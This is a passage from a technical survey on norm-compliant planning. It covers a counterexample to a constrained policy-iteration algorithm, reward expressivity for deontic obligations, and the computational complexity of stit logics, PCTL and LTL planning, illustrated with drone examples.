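Their theorem states that the algorithm ends with a feasible policy that is a local optimum, meaning that no single change of action would improve utility without breaking the constraint. The proof relies on step 4, which is supposed to keep "only those actions that ensure continued satisfaction of the constraint". If it does, every later policy is feasible, since the first one is.

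### A loop that passes the test

A small example shows that the claim about step 4 is false. A drone at a depot $s$ can fly to the hospital or to a charging station $s'$, from which it always returns to the depot. It ought to eventually reach the hospital with a probability of at least 0.9. It earns 1 point for each visit to the charging station and nothing otherwise.

The first policy flies straight to the hospital, so $x_s = 1$. A drone at the charging station would return to the depot and then fly to the hospital, so $x_{s'} = 1$. Flying to the charging station therefore has $Y = 1$ and passes the test. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it also raises the value at the depot from 0 to $0.9 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 4.74$. The algorithm switches to this action, and the drone shuttles between the depot and the charging station forever.

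The next pass doesn't correct this. If the program computes that both probabilities are now 0, only the flight to the hospital passes the test. But step 5 switches actions only if that improves utility, and this switch would reduce the value from 4.74 to 0. Taken literally, the published formula for $x$ uses the probabilities from the previous iteration, so both would stay at 1 and the program wouldn't detect the breach. Either way, the policy is stable, so the algorithm returns it even though the drone never reaches the hospital.

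The error is that $Y$ measures the probability of satisfying the norm if the agent takes the new action once and then goes back to its old policy, whereas a policy without memory takes the new action every time it returns to $s$. This difference is harmless for discounted reward, because an action that is better once is also better when the agent always takes it. But when the goal is to eventually reach some state, an agent that always takes the new action may never get there, because each return to $s$ can postpone the arrival again.

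Ohlmann and colleagues help explain when step-by-step tests are sound. They prove that a set of local conditions guarantees a formula in the "safe" part of PCTL, which contains "always" but not "until". For example, a drone that shuttles forever without visiting the playground or the hospital satisfies a norm to stay out of the playground, but not a norm to reach the hospital.

The test can also let a policy become unsafe in the same way that a simple shield does. Suppose the drone can wait beside the playground, with a 10% risk at each step that a gust blows it in, or leave and safely reach the hospital. Waiting once and then leaving has $Y = 0.9$, which passes a threshold of 0.75. But once the policy is to wait in that cell, the drone waits at every step until a gust blows it into the playground.

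### A test that is also too strict

In other cases, the test rejects policies that satisfy the norm. The constraint applies to the starting state, but step 4 applies the threshold in every state from which the norm is still achievable. Suppose a gust blows the drone to a cell from which even the best policy has only a 15% chance of satisfying the norm. No action there passes a threshold of 0.75, so the algorithm has no action to choose, even if such gusts are rare enough that the flight as a whole can meet the constraint. The current action passes only if its own probability of satisfying the norm is at least $\lambda$, although Makarova and Abbas argue that it always passes.

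This strictness probably affected one of their experiments, in which a robot in a small grid had to reach a target cell with a probability of at least 0.3. The best policy is worth 78.71, but the algorithm found one worth only 26.03. Under the best policy, the robot reaches the target with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise apparently heads for a cell worth 20 points, from which it can't reach the target. The test would reject the move towards that cell because the move has a probability of 0 of reaching the target, although the policy as a whole satisfies the norm.

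The program could fix both problems by putting the new action into the policy before accepting a switch, recomputing the probability from the starting state, and rejecting the switch if that probability is below $\lambda$. This would detect the loop between the depot and the charging station, while still allowing bad positions that the agent rarely reaches. The rest of the proof would then work, since there are finitely many deterministic policies and every switch raises the value. Each candidate switch would require an extra model check.

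Makarova and Abbas checked whether the final policy satisfied the norm in each experiment, so their published results don't depend on the faulty step. The algorithm found the best deterministic policy under both norms they tried on a four-state model, but it got stuck in a local optimum both times on the robot's six-state grid. They therefore added exploration, so that with probability $\epsilon$ the program picks a random action that passes the test and accepts it even if it lowers utility.

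The harder test on this grid required the robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. Makarova and Abbas ran the algorithm 100 times for each of several values of $\epsilon$. At the best setting, $\epsilon = 0.4$, it reached the global optimum in 42 runs. At lower values it explored less and often stayed in a local optimum, and at much higher values it never stopped changing the policy.

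That is a weak result for such a small problem. The robot has two actions in each of four states and one in each of the other two, so there are only 16 deterministic policies, two of which are optimal. A random guess would find an optimal policy one time in eight, and trying all 16 would always find one. The experiments illustrate how the algorithm works but give little reason to expect it to find the best policy in a large model. Makarova and Abbas call a guarantee of global optimality an open challenge. For avoidance norms, the risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues already comes close to such a guarantee.

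### Which reward does the duty come from?

All these methods take the PCTL formula inside the "ought" and ignore the deontic operator around it. This creates a puzzle about what the operator means. The strategic ought depends on the agent's optimal policies, and the drone's optimal policy almost always crosses the playground, so the formula

$$\otimes\big[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}:\ P_{\ge 0.75}[\,G\,\neg\mathit{playground}\,]\big]$$

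is false. Correcting the policy doesn't make it true, because the correction leaves the reward, and therefore the optimal policies, unchanged. The corrected drone satisfies a requirement that it formally has no duty to satisfy. It even breaks its formal duty to make crossing the playground likely.

Makarova and Abbas propose that the duty comes from the implicit reward behind the norm, which they call $R_d$. The best feasible policy is then the one with the highest mission reward among all policies that are optimal for $R_d$.

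This works only if some reward makes exactly the feasible policies optimal, and often none does. In the example with two routes, the feasible policies take the short route with probability $p \le 0.5$, and no reward makes exactly those policies optimal. If $R_d$ favours the safe route, only $p = 0$ is optimal, which excludes the even mix that earns 5 points. If $R_d$ treats the routes equally, every $p$ is optimal, including $p = 1$, which breaks the norm.

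Deterministic policies have the same problem. Suppose a drone passes through two gaps between buildings next to the playground. In each gap, it can fly slowly without risk or fast with a 15% risk that a gust blows it into the playground. The drone stays out of the playground with a probability of 0.85 if it flies fast once, but only 0.72 if it flies fast twice. At a threshold of 0.75, it may fly fast through either gap but not both. A reward that made both speeds optimal in each gap would also make it optimal to fly fast twice.

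*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward exactly when each state can be given a list of acceptable actions so that the set consists of every policy that chooses only from these lists. A limit on total risk doesn't define such a set, because whether the drone may fly fast in one gap depends on what it does in the other. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already shown that no reward can capture some sets of acceptable behaviours, and had given an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

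A designer can make such a reward possible in two ways. One is to use several rewards together. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that these can capture any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The other is to add information to the state, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions as a remedy for a similar counterexample. If the state records whether the drone flew fast through the first gap, $R_d$ can subtract a point when it also flies fast through the second.

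But to write this reward, the designer has to work out from the formula which policies are feasible. This is circular, because the obligation is supposed to follow from what is best, which depends on $R_d$, and $R_d$ is now derived from the obligation. Makarova and Abbas concede that this circularity seems to make a separate deontic reward unnecessary. They see this as a problem for stit logics of obligation, whose basic premise is that obligations derive from values.

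A designer can avoid the circle by taking obligations from outside norms instead of from a reward. Makarova and Abbas themselves note that basing obligations on a reward is natural but not essential, and Lyon and van Berkel's models do without one. Under outside norms, the drone would have a duty to stay out of the playground because the city imposed it, and the corrected policy would fulfil a duty the drone really has.

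The reward-based ought would still be useful for showing what a mission reward obliges an agent to do, but it would need a different symbol from the ought that expresses the city's norm. With two operators, a designer could write that the drone's mission requires it to make a crossing likely while the city requires it to make one unlikely. A single operator can't express this conflict, because its obligations never contradict each other.

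## What can be computed, and at what cost

A program can check a drone's policy against a norm in seconds, but no program can find a suitable policy for every norm that PCTL can express. Problems of intermediate difficulty differ mainly in how many possibilities a program must consider and whether it can consider them one at a time.

A problem is usually manageable if it can be solved in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and most computer scientists expect that no fast method solves all its cases. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs.

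### Checking one policy

A program can find the chance that a drone with a fixed policy ever enters the playground by solving one linear equation per cell. Each equation sets the chance from that cell equal to the weighted average of the chances from the cells the drone can move to next. Solving $n$ such equations takes at most about $n^3$ steps. If one probability bound contains another, the program checks the inner one first, marks the cells where it holds, and treats the mark as an ordinary fact when it checks the outer one.

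The total time is therefore polynomial in the number of states and proportional to both the length of the formula and the largest deadline in it. A deadline of "within 1,000,000 steps" takes a million rounds of calculation, although the number has only seven digits. Linear programming can also find the highest or lowest probability that any policy achieves, and it runs in polynomial time.

These bounds depend on the number of states, which multiplies with every variable the designer adds. Suppose a drone flies over 16 cells where one person is walking, and the model tracks both their positions, 20 battery levels and ten yes-or-no labels for norms the drone may have broken. The model then has $16 \times 20 \times 1{,}024 \times 16$ states, or about 5.2 million. Adding a second person raises the total to about 84 million. A description of this model fits on a page, so a method that is polynomial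 in the number of states can still be exponential in the length of the description.

For norms with a deadline, simulation avoids the problem. About 18,500 simulated flights are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states the model has. The result is an estimate, so it can't settle whether a probability of 0.751 meets a threshold of 0.75.

### Proving what holds in every model

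Theorem proving is harder than model checking because it requires deciding whether a formula is valid, meaning true in every model, as "ought implies can" is. A formula is satisfiable if it is true in at least one model, and it is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. A program that can decide either validity or satisfiability can therefore decide both.

*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) shows that satisfiability in stit logic without temporal operators is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more, whether the formulas use $\mathit{cstit}$ or $\mathit{dstit}$. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that a solution may be exponentially long and can take exponential time to check.

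The jump comes from the independence of agents. If Jade's choices are the columns of a grid and Kai's are the rows, every column has to cross every row. A short formula can require exponentially many rows and columns, and the program then has to fill in the whole grid consistently. The grid also implies that if Jade sees to it that Kai sees to it that $A$, then $A$ was already settled, because Jade can't choose Kai's row. Balbiani and colleagues use this result to simplify the logic.

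A satisfiable formula of length $m$ about individual agents has a model with at most $2^m$ worlds, which limits the search. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved that satisfiability is undecidable when formulas can express what groups see to and there are at least three agents, so the search has no such limit for groups.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved that group stit is undecidable by translating into it a logic already known to be undecidable. In that logic, a world is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, and the operator $\Box_i$ means "at every point that differs from this one only in coordinate $i$". If each agent picks one coordinate, the group of everyone except agent $i$ fixes all the others, so $\Box_i$ describes what this group guarantees. A program that decided group stit would therefore decide the other logic.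 Herzig and Schwarzentruber also proved that no finite list of axioms captures group stit.

This matters for self-driving cars because the duty to give somebody the right of way belonged to all the cars as a group. Checking that duty on one finite model is still easy, since the program only has to go through the listed choices. It is difficult to work out what follows from a set of group duties in every possible traffic situation.

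### Restrictions that make group reasoning possible

Limiting each agent's number of choices removes the undecidability. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, number each agent's actions in binary and express "the group sees to it that $A$" as "$A$ holds whenever the group's digits have their current values". Three cars with four actions each need six digits, which gives 64 joint actions. Their translation implies that satisfiability is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents and fixed limit on choices. If the limit isn't fixed in advance, the translated problem can take nondeterministic exponential time.

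A drone with four moves satisfies such a limit. A human driver can turn the wheel by any angle, so the designer has to decide that a few kinds of manoeuvre are enough. A proof about this simplified driver may not apply to a real one.

A designer can also restrict the formulas. Schwarzentruber and Semmling, in *STIT is dangerously undecidable* (2014), consider formulas that apply "the group sees to it that" only to plain facts, and never to another statement about agency. Such a formula can say that the cars are able to prevent a crash together. It may contain two kinds of negation:

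- **Of an ability:** the cars are not able to prevent a crash together.
- **Of an action within an ability:** it is possible that the first car yields while the other two do not ensure that the junction is clear.

If the language allows only one of these, satisfiability is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents. If it allows both, the problem is undecidable for more than three agents. Schwarzentruber and Semmling suggest handling the NP-complete cases with the solvers engineers already use for large logic problems.

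### A prover that shows its reasons

In 2024, Lyon and van Berkel built a decision procedure for the dominance ought with any number of individual agents, with or without a limit on their choices. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) gave proof-search algorithms for stit logics without obligation. The 2024 procedure takes a formula and tries to construct a world where it is false. It adds more worlds as the formula's operators require, and records which worlds share a choice and which are ideal for which agent. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the attempts together form a proof that the formula is valid. If one succeeds, the program returns the worlds it built as a finite counter-model.

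This search can run forever without a safeguard. For example, to refute the formula "agent 1 can ensure $p$, or agent 2 can ensure $q$", every world needs a companion in agent 1's choice where $p$ is false, and another in agent 2's choice where $q$ is false. Each companion the program adds for one purpose needs a companion for the other, so the program keeps adding worlds, even though a single world where $p$ and $q$ are both false refutes the formula. Lyon and van Berkel therefore stop expanding a world if an earlier world on the same branch of the search has the same formulas and the same ideal markings. They point out that a 2020 procedure by Negri and Pavlović lacks such a check and can fail on this example.

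They apply the procedure to Yara, who has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon:

| Question | What the program knows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ought Yara to walk? | Walking gets her there by noon | No, with a counter-model in which she arrives another way |
| Ought Yara to walk? | Only walking gets her there by noon | Yes, with a proof |
| May she take the car? | Nothing about how long the car takes | Yes, since no duty against it follows |
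| Can she also collect Lisa's parcel, as promised? | She can't do both | No, with a proof that the duties and facts are inconsistent |

The third answer needs care because the test looks only for a derived duty *not* to take the car, so the car passes even if the drive takes two hours, unless somebody has entered that fact. The order of the questions also matters, since a program that skipped the last one could use the contradiction to "prove" both that Yara ought to walk and that she ought not to.

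The counter-models are the most useful part for a designer, because they show which missing fact would change the answer. Lyon and van Berkel say the proofs are suited to experts and may be longer than necessary. They prove that the search always ends, but do not bound how long it takes. Because the logic contains ordinary stit logic, deciding it for two or more agents with unlimited choices is NEXPTIME-hard. The termination argument by itself allows a number of worlds doubly exponential in the formula's length. They leave writing and testing a prover to future work.

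The procedure also covers only a single moment. In 2024 Lyon and van Berkel listed as open whether several versions with time are decidable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagined a theorem prover inside a car that tracks which duties carry over to the next moment. It would need such a version, or would have to be restricted to the few patterns of inheritance that they proved by hand.

### Finding a policy

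Finding a policy that meets a single bound, such as $P_{\ge 0.75}[G\,\neg\mathit{playground}]$, is easy because the program only needs the policy most likely to satisfy the formula in brackets. The task becomes hard when the policy must also meet a second requirement, even if that is only to earn as many points as possible.

Suppose a dispatcher sends the drone at random through one of three corridors, each with probability 1/3. In every corridor, the drone can fly slowly without risk or fast for extra points:

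| Corridor | Points for flying fast | Chance of being blown into the playground |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 |
| B | 7 | 0.25 |
| C | 7 | 0.25 |

The drone must stay out of the playground with probability at least 5/6, so the risks in the corridors where it flies fast can total at most 0.5. The best deterministic policy is to fly fast in B and C, for an average of $14/3 = 4.67$ points. Choosing where to fly fast is a knapsack problem, which means picking the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Knapsack is NP-hard, and any knapsack problem can be written as corridors in this way, so finding the best deterministic policy under a probability bound is also NP-hard.

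A step-by-step search can get stuck in this example. A drone that flies fast only in A earns 3.33 points on average. Flying fast in B or C as well would break the norm, and slowing down in A would lose points, so no single change helps. Makarova and Abbas guarantee only a local optimum of this kind. A global guarantee is difficult to obtain because, by the hardness result, an algorithm that always found the best deterministic policy in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in NP, also in polynomial time.

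Randomized policies make this problem easy. The program sorts the corridors by points per unit of risk and uses up the risk allowance in that order. The drone always flies fast in A and flies fast in B 80% of the time, for an average of 5.2 points. More generally, linear programming finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time when both the reward and the constraint are discounted sums.

Arbitrary PCTL formulas can combine or nest several bounds, and the result depends on what kind of policy the designer allows:

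- **Deterministic, without memory.** The problem is NP-complete. A program can check any proposed policy in polynomial time, and the corridor example shows the hardness if we replace the points with a second probability that has to be high enough.
- **Randomized, without memory.** The unknown probabilities multiply each other along a route, which gives polynomial equations instead of linear ones. Algorithms exist that solve them in polynomial space, though they may take exponential time.
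- **With unlimited memory.** Brázdil, Brožek, Forejt and Kučera proved in 2006 that the problem is undecidable, even for a small part of PCTL. A policy with memory can behave differently after every history, and nested bounds can make demands on its behaviour after each of them.

The last result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a risk budget without nested bounds is enough for norms that only require an agent to avoid certain states.

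### Norms written in LTL

An LTL norm requires a different kind of memory, which Kasenberg and Scheutz represent with a deterministic Rabin automaton. The automaton accepts a sequence of events if the sequence takes it through certain states only finitely often and certain others infinitely often. Each automaton included in the product with the MDP multiplies the state count by its own number of states.

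That number can be large even for a simple norm. Suppose the drone has to send a report exactly ten steps after every crossing of the playground. The automaton has to record which of the last ten steps were crossings, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities. With a delay of 20 steps, there are more than a million. In the worst case, the number grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in 1995 that planning for LTL in an MDP requires time of this order in the worst case, although the time remains polynomial in the size of the MDP.

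Several short norms enlarge the problem just as one long norm does. Ten norms with two-state automata can multiply the number of states by 1,024. The choices to keep or suspend each norm multiply the number of actions by the same factor, so each original state-action pair can become about a million pairs.

PCTL avoids these automata by placing a probability bound around each temporal operator, but this means it can't directly bound the probability of a longer pattern, such as every crossing on a flight being followed by a report. A designer who needs such patterns can keep the formulas short or, if only the most recent crossing matters, add a counter to the state.

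### Learning when the environment is unknown

All these methods assume the designer knows the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them faces a limit that more computing power doesn't remove.

Suppose a drone has to wait forever in one of two places and never enter the playground. The first place is completely safe, but in the second, a gust has a one-in-a-million chance per step of blowing the drone into the playground. Waiting in the first place satisfies the norm with probability 1, and waiting in the second with probability 0, because a gust is bound to come eventually. But if the drone tries each place for 1,000 steps, it has a 99.9% chance of noticing no difference. No number of steps fixed in advance is enough to tell the two places apart in every environment, because the chance of a gust could be smaller still.

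In linear temporal logic (LTL), the truth of some formulas, such as "never enter the playground" and "eventually reach the hospital", can remain unsettled for an unlimited time. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2022 that, for every such formula, no learning algorithm can guarantee that it will probably find a nearly optimal policy within a number of trials that depends only on the size of the environment and the accuracy required.

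Learning a nearly optimal policy can be guaranteed if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. If the drone has to stay out for only 1,000 steps, the worse place has a 0.1% chance of a violation, so even a drone that picks it has a nearly optimal policy. Discounting has a similar effect because violations in the distant future count for almost nothing. A nearly optimal policy can therefore be learned with the penalties of Neufeld and colleagues, but only because they replace "never" with a discounted count of violations.

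Knowledge of the environment also helps. If the designer knows that every possible gust has at least a 1% chance of occurring per step, 500 steps in a place will reveal a gust that can occur there with over 99% probability. In this example, a map of the possible transitions would be enough, since the safe place is the one with no path into the playground.

### Rules and whole processes

Reasoning about written norms takes the least computation when they are expressed as defeasible rules. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute all the conclusions of a defeasible theory in linear time if the rules contain no variables. The program counts the unproved conditions of each rule and lowers the count whenever it proves one, so it handles each occurrence of a condition only once.

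Most written norms contain variables. "A drone must give way to any drone that carries urgent cargo to a hospital" mentions two drones and a hospital. With 100 drones and 100 hospitals, it stands for a million rules, and the defeasible reasoner's running time is linear in that number. Answer set programs are harder to solve even without variables, since deciding whether one has an answer set is NP-complete for rules with a single conclusion. The solver may have to try combinations of assumptions, which the defeasible reasoner never has to do.

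The linear bound applies to one situation at a time. It is enough for a supervisor that checks at each step which actions are allowed, but not for a designer who wants to know whether a whole delivery procedure complies. A procedure with 30 yes-or-no decisions can run in more than a billion ways. Each decision may trigger a duty that restricts later ones, such as keeping the lights on after choosing to fly low at night.

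Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen proved in 2015 that deciding whether *some* run of such a process complies with a set of conditional duties with deadlines is NP-complete. Deciding whether *every* run complies is coNP-complete, so a violating run is quick to check but may be hard to find. A supervisor avoids this computation by not looking ahead, but the drone can then obey every rule until all its remaining options break one.

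### The problems from easiest to hardest

| Problem | Input | Complexity | Practical workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving duties from defeasible rules | Rules without variables, facts, priorities | Linear | Generate only the rule instances that the situation needs |
| Checking a policy | Markov chain and PCTL formula | Polynomial in the states, linear in the formula and its largest deadline | Drop irrelevant variables or simulate |
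| Finding a policy for one bound on an "until" formula | MDP and threshold | Polynomial | None needed for moderate models |
| Finding the best randomized policy | MDP with discounted reward and discounted constraint | Polynomial | None needed for moderate models |
| Finding the best deterministic policy | MDP, reward and one probability bound | NP-hard | Randomize, or restart a local search many times |
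| Checking all runs of a process | Process and conditional duties with deadlines | coNP-complete | Check each action as it comes, with a safe fallback |
| Deciding satisfiability for individual agents | Stit formula without time | NP-complete for one agent, NEXPTIME-complete for more | Limit the number of agents and choices |
| Planning for an LTL norm | MDP and formula | Polynomial in the MDP, doubly exponential in the formula | Use short formulas with deadlines |
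| Learning a policy for an LTL norm | Unknown environment | No general guarantee unless a fixed number of steps settles the formula | Add a deadline, or supply a minimum transition probability |
| Deciding satisfiability for groups | Stit formula without time, three or more agents | Undecidable | Limit the choices or the use of negation |
| Finding a policy with unlimited memory | MDP and any PCTL formula | Undecidable | Use avoidance norms with a budget of risk |
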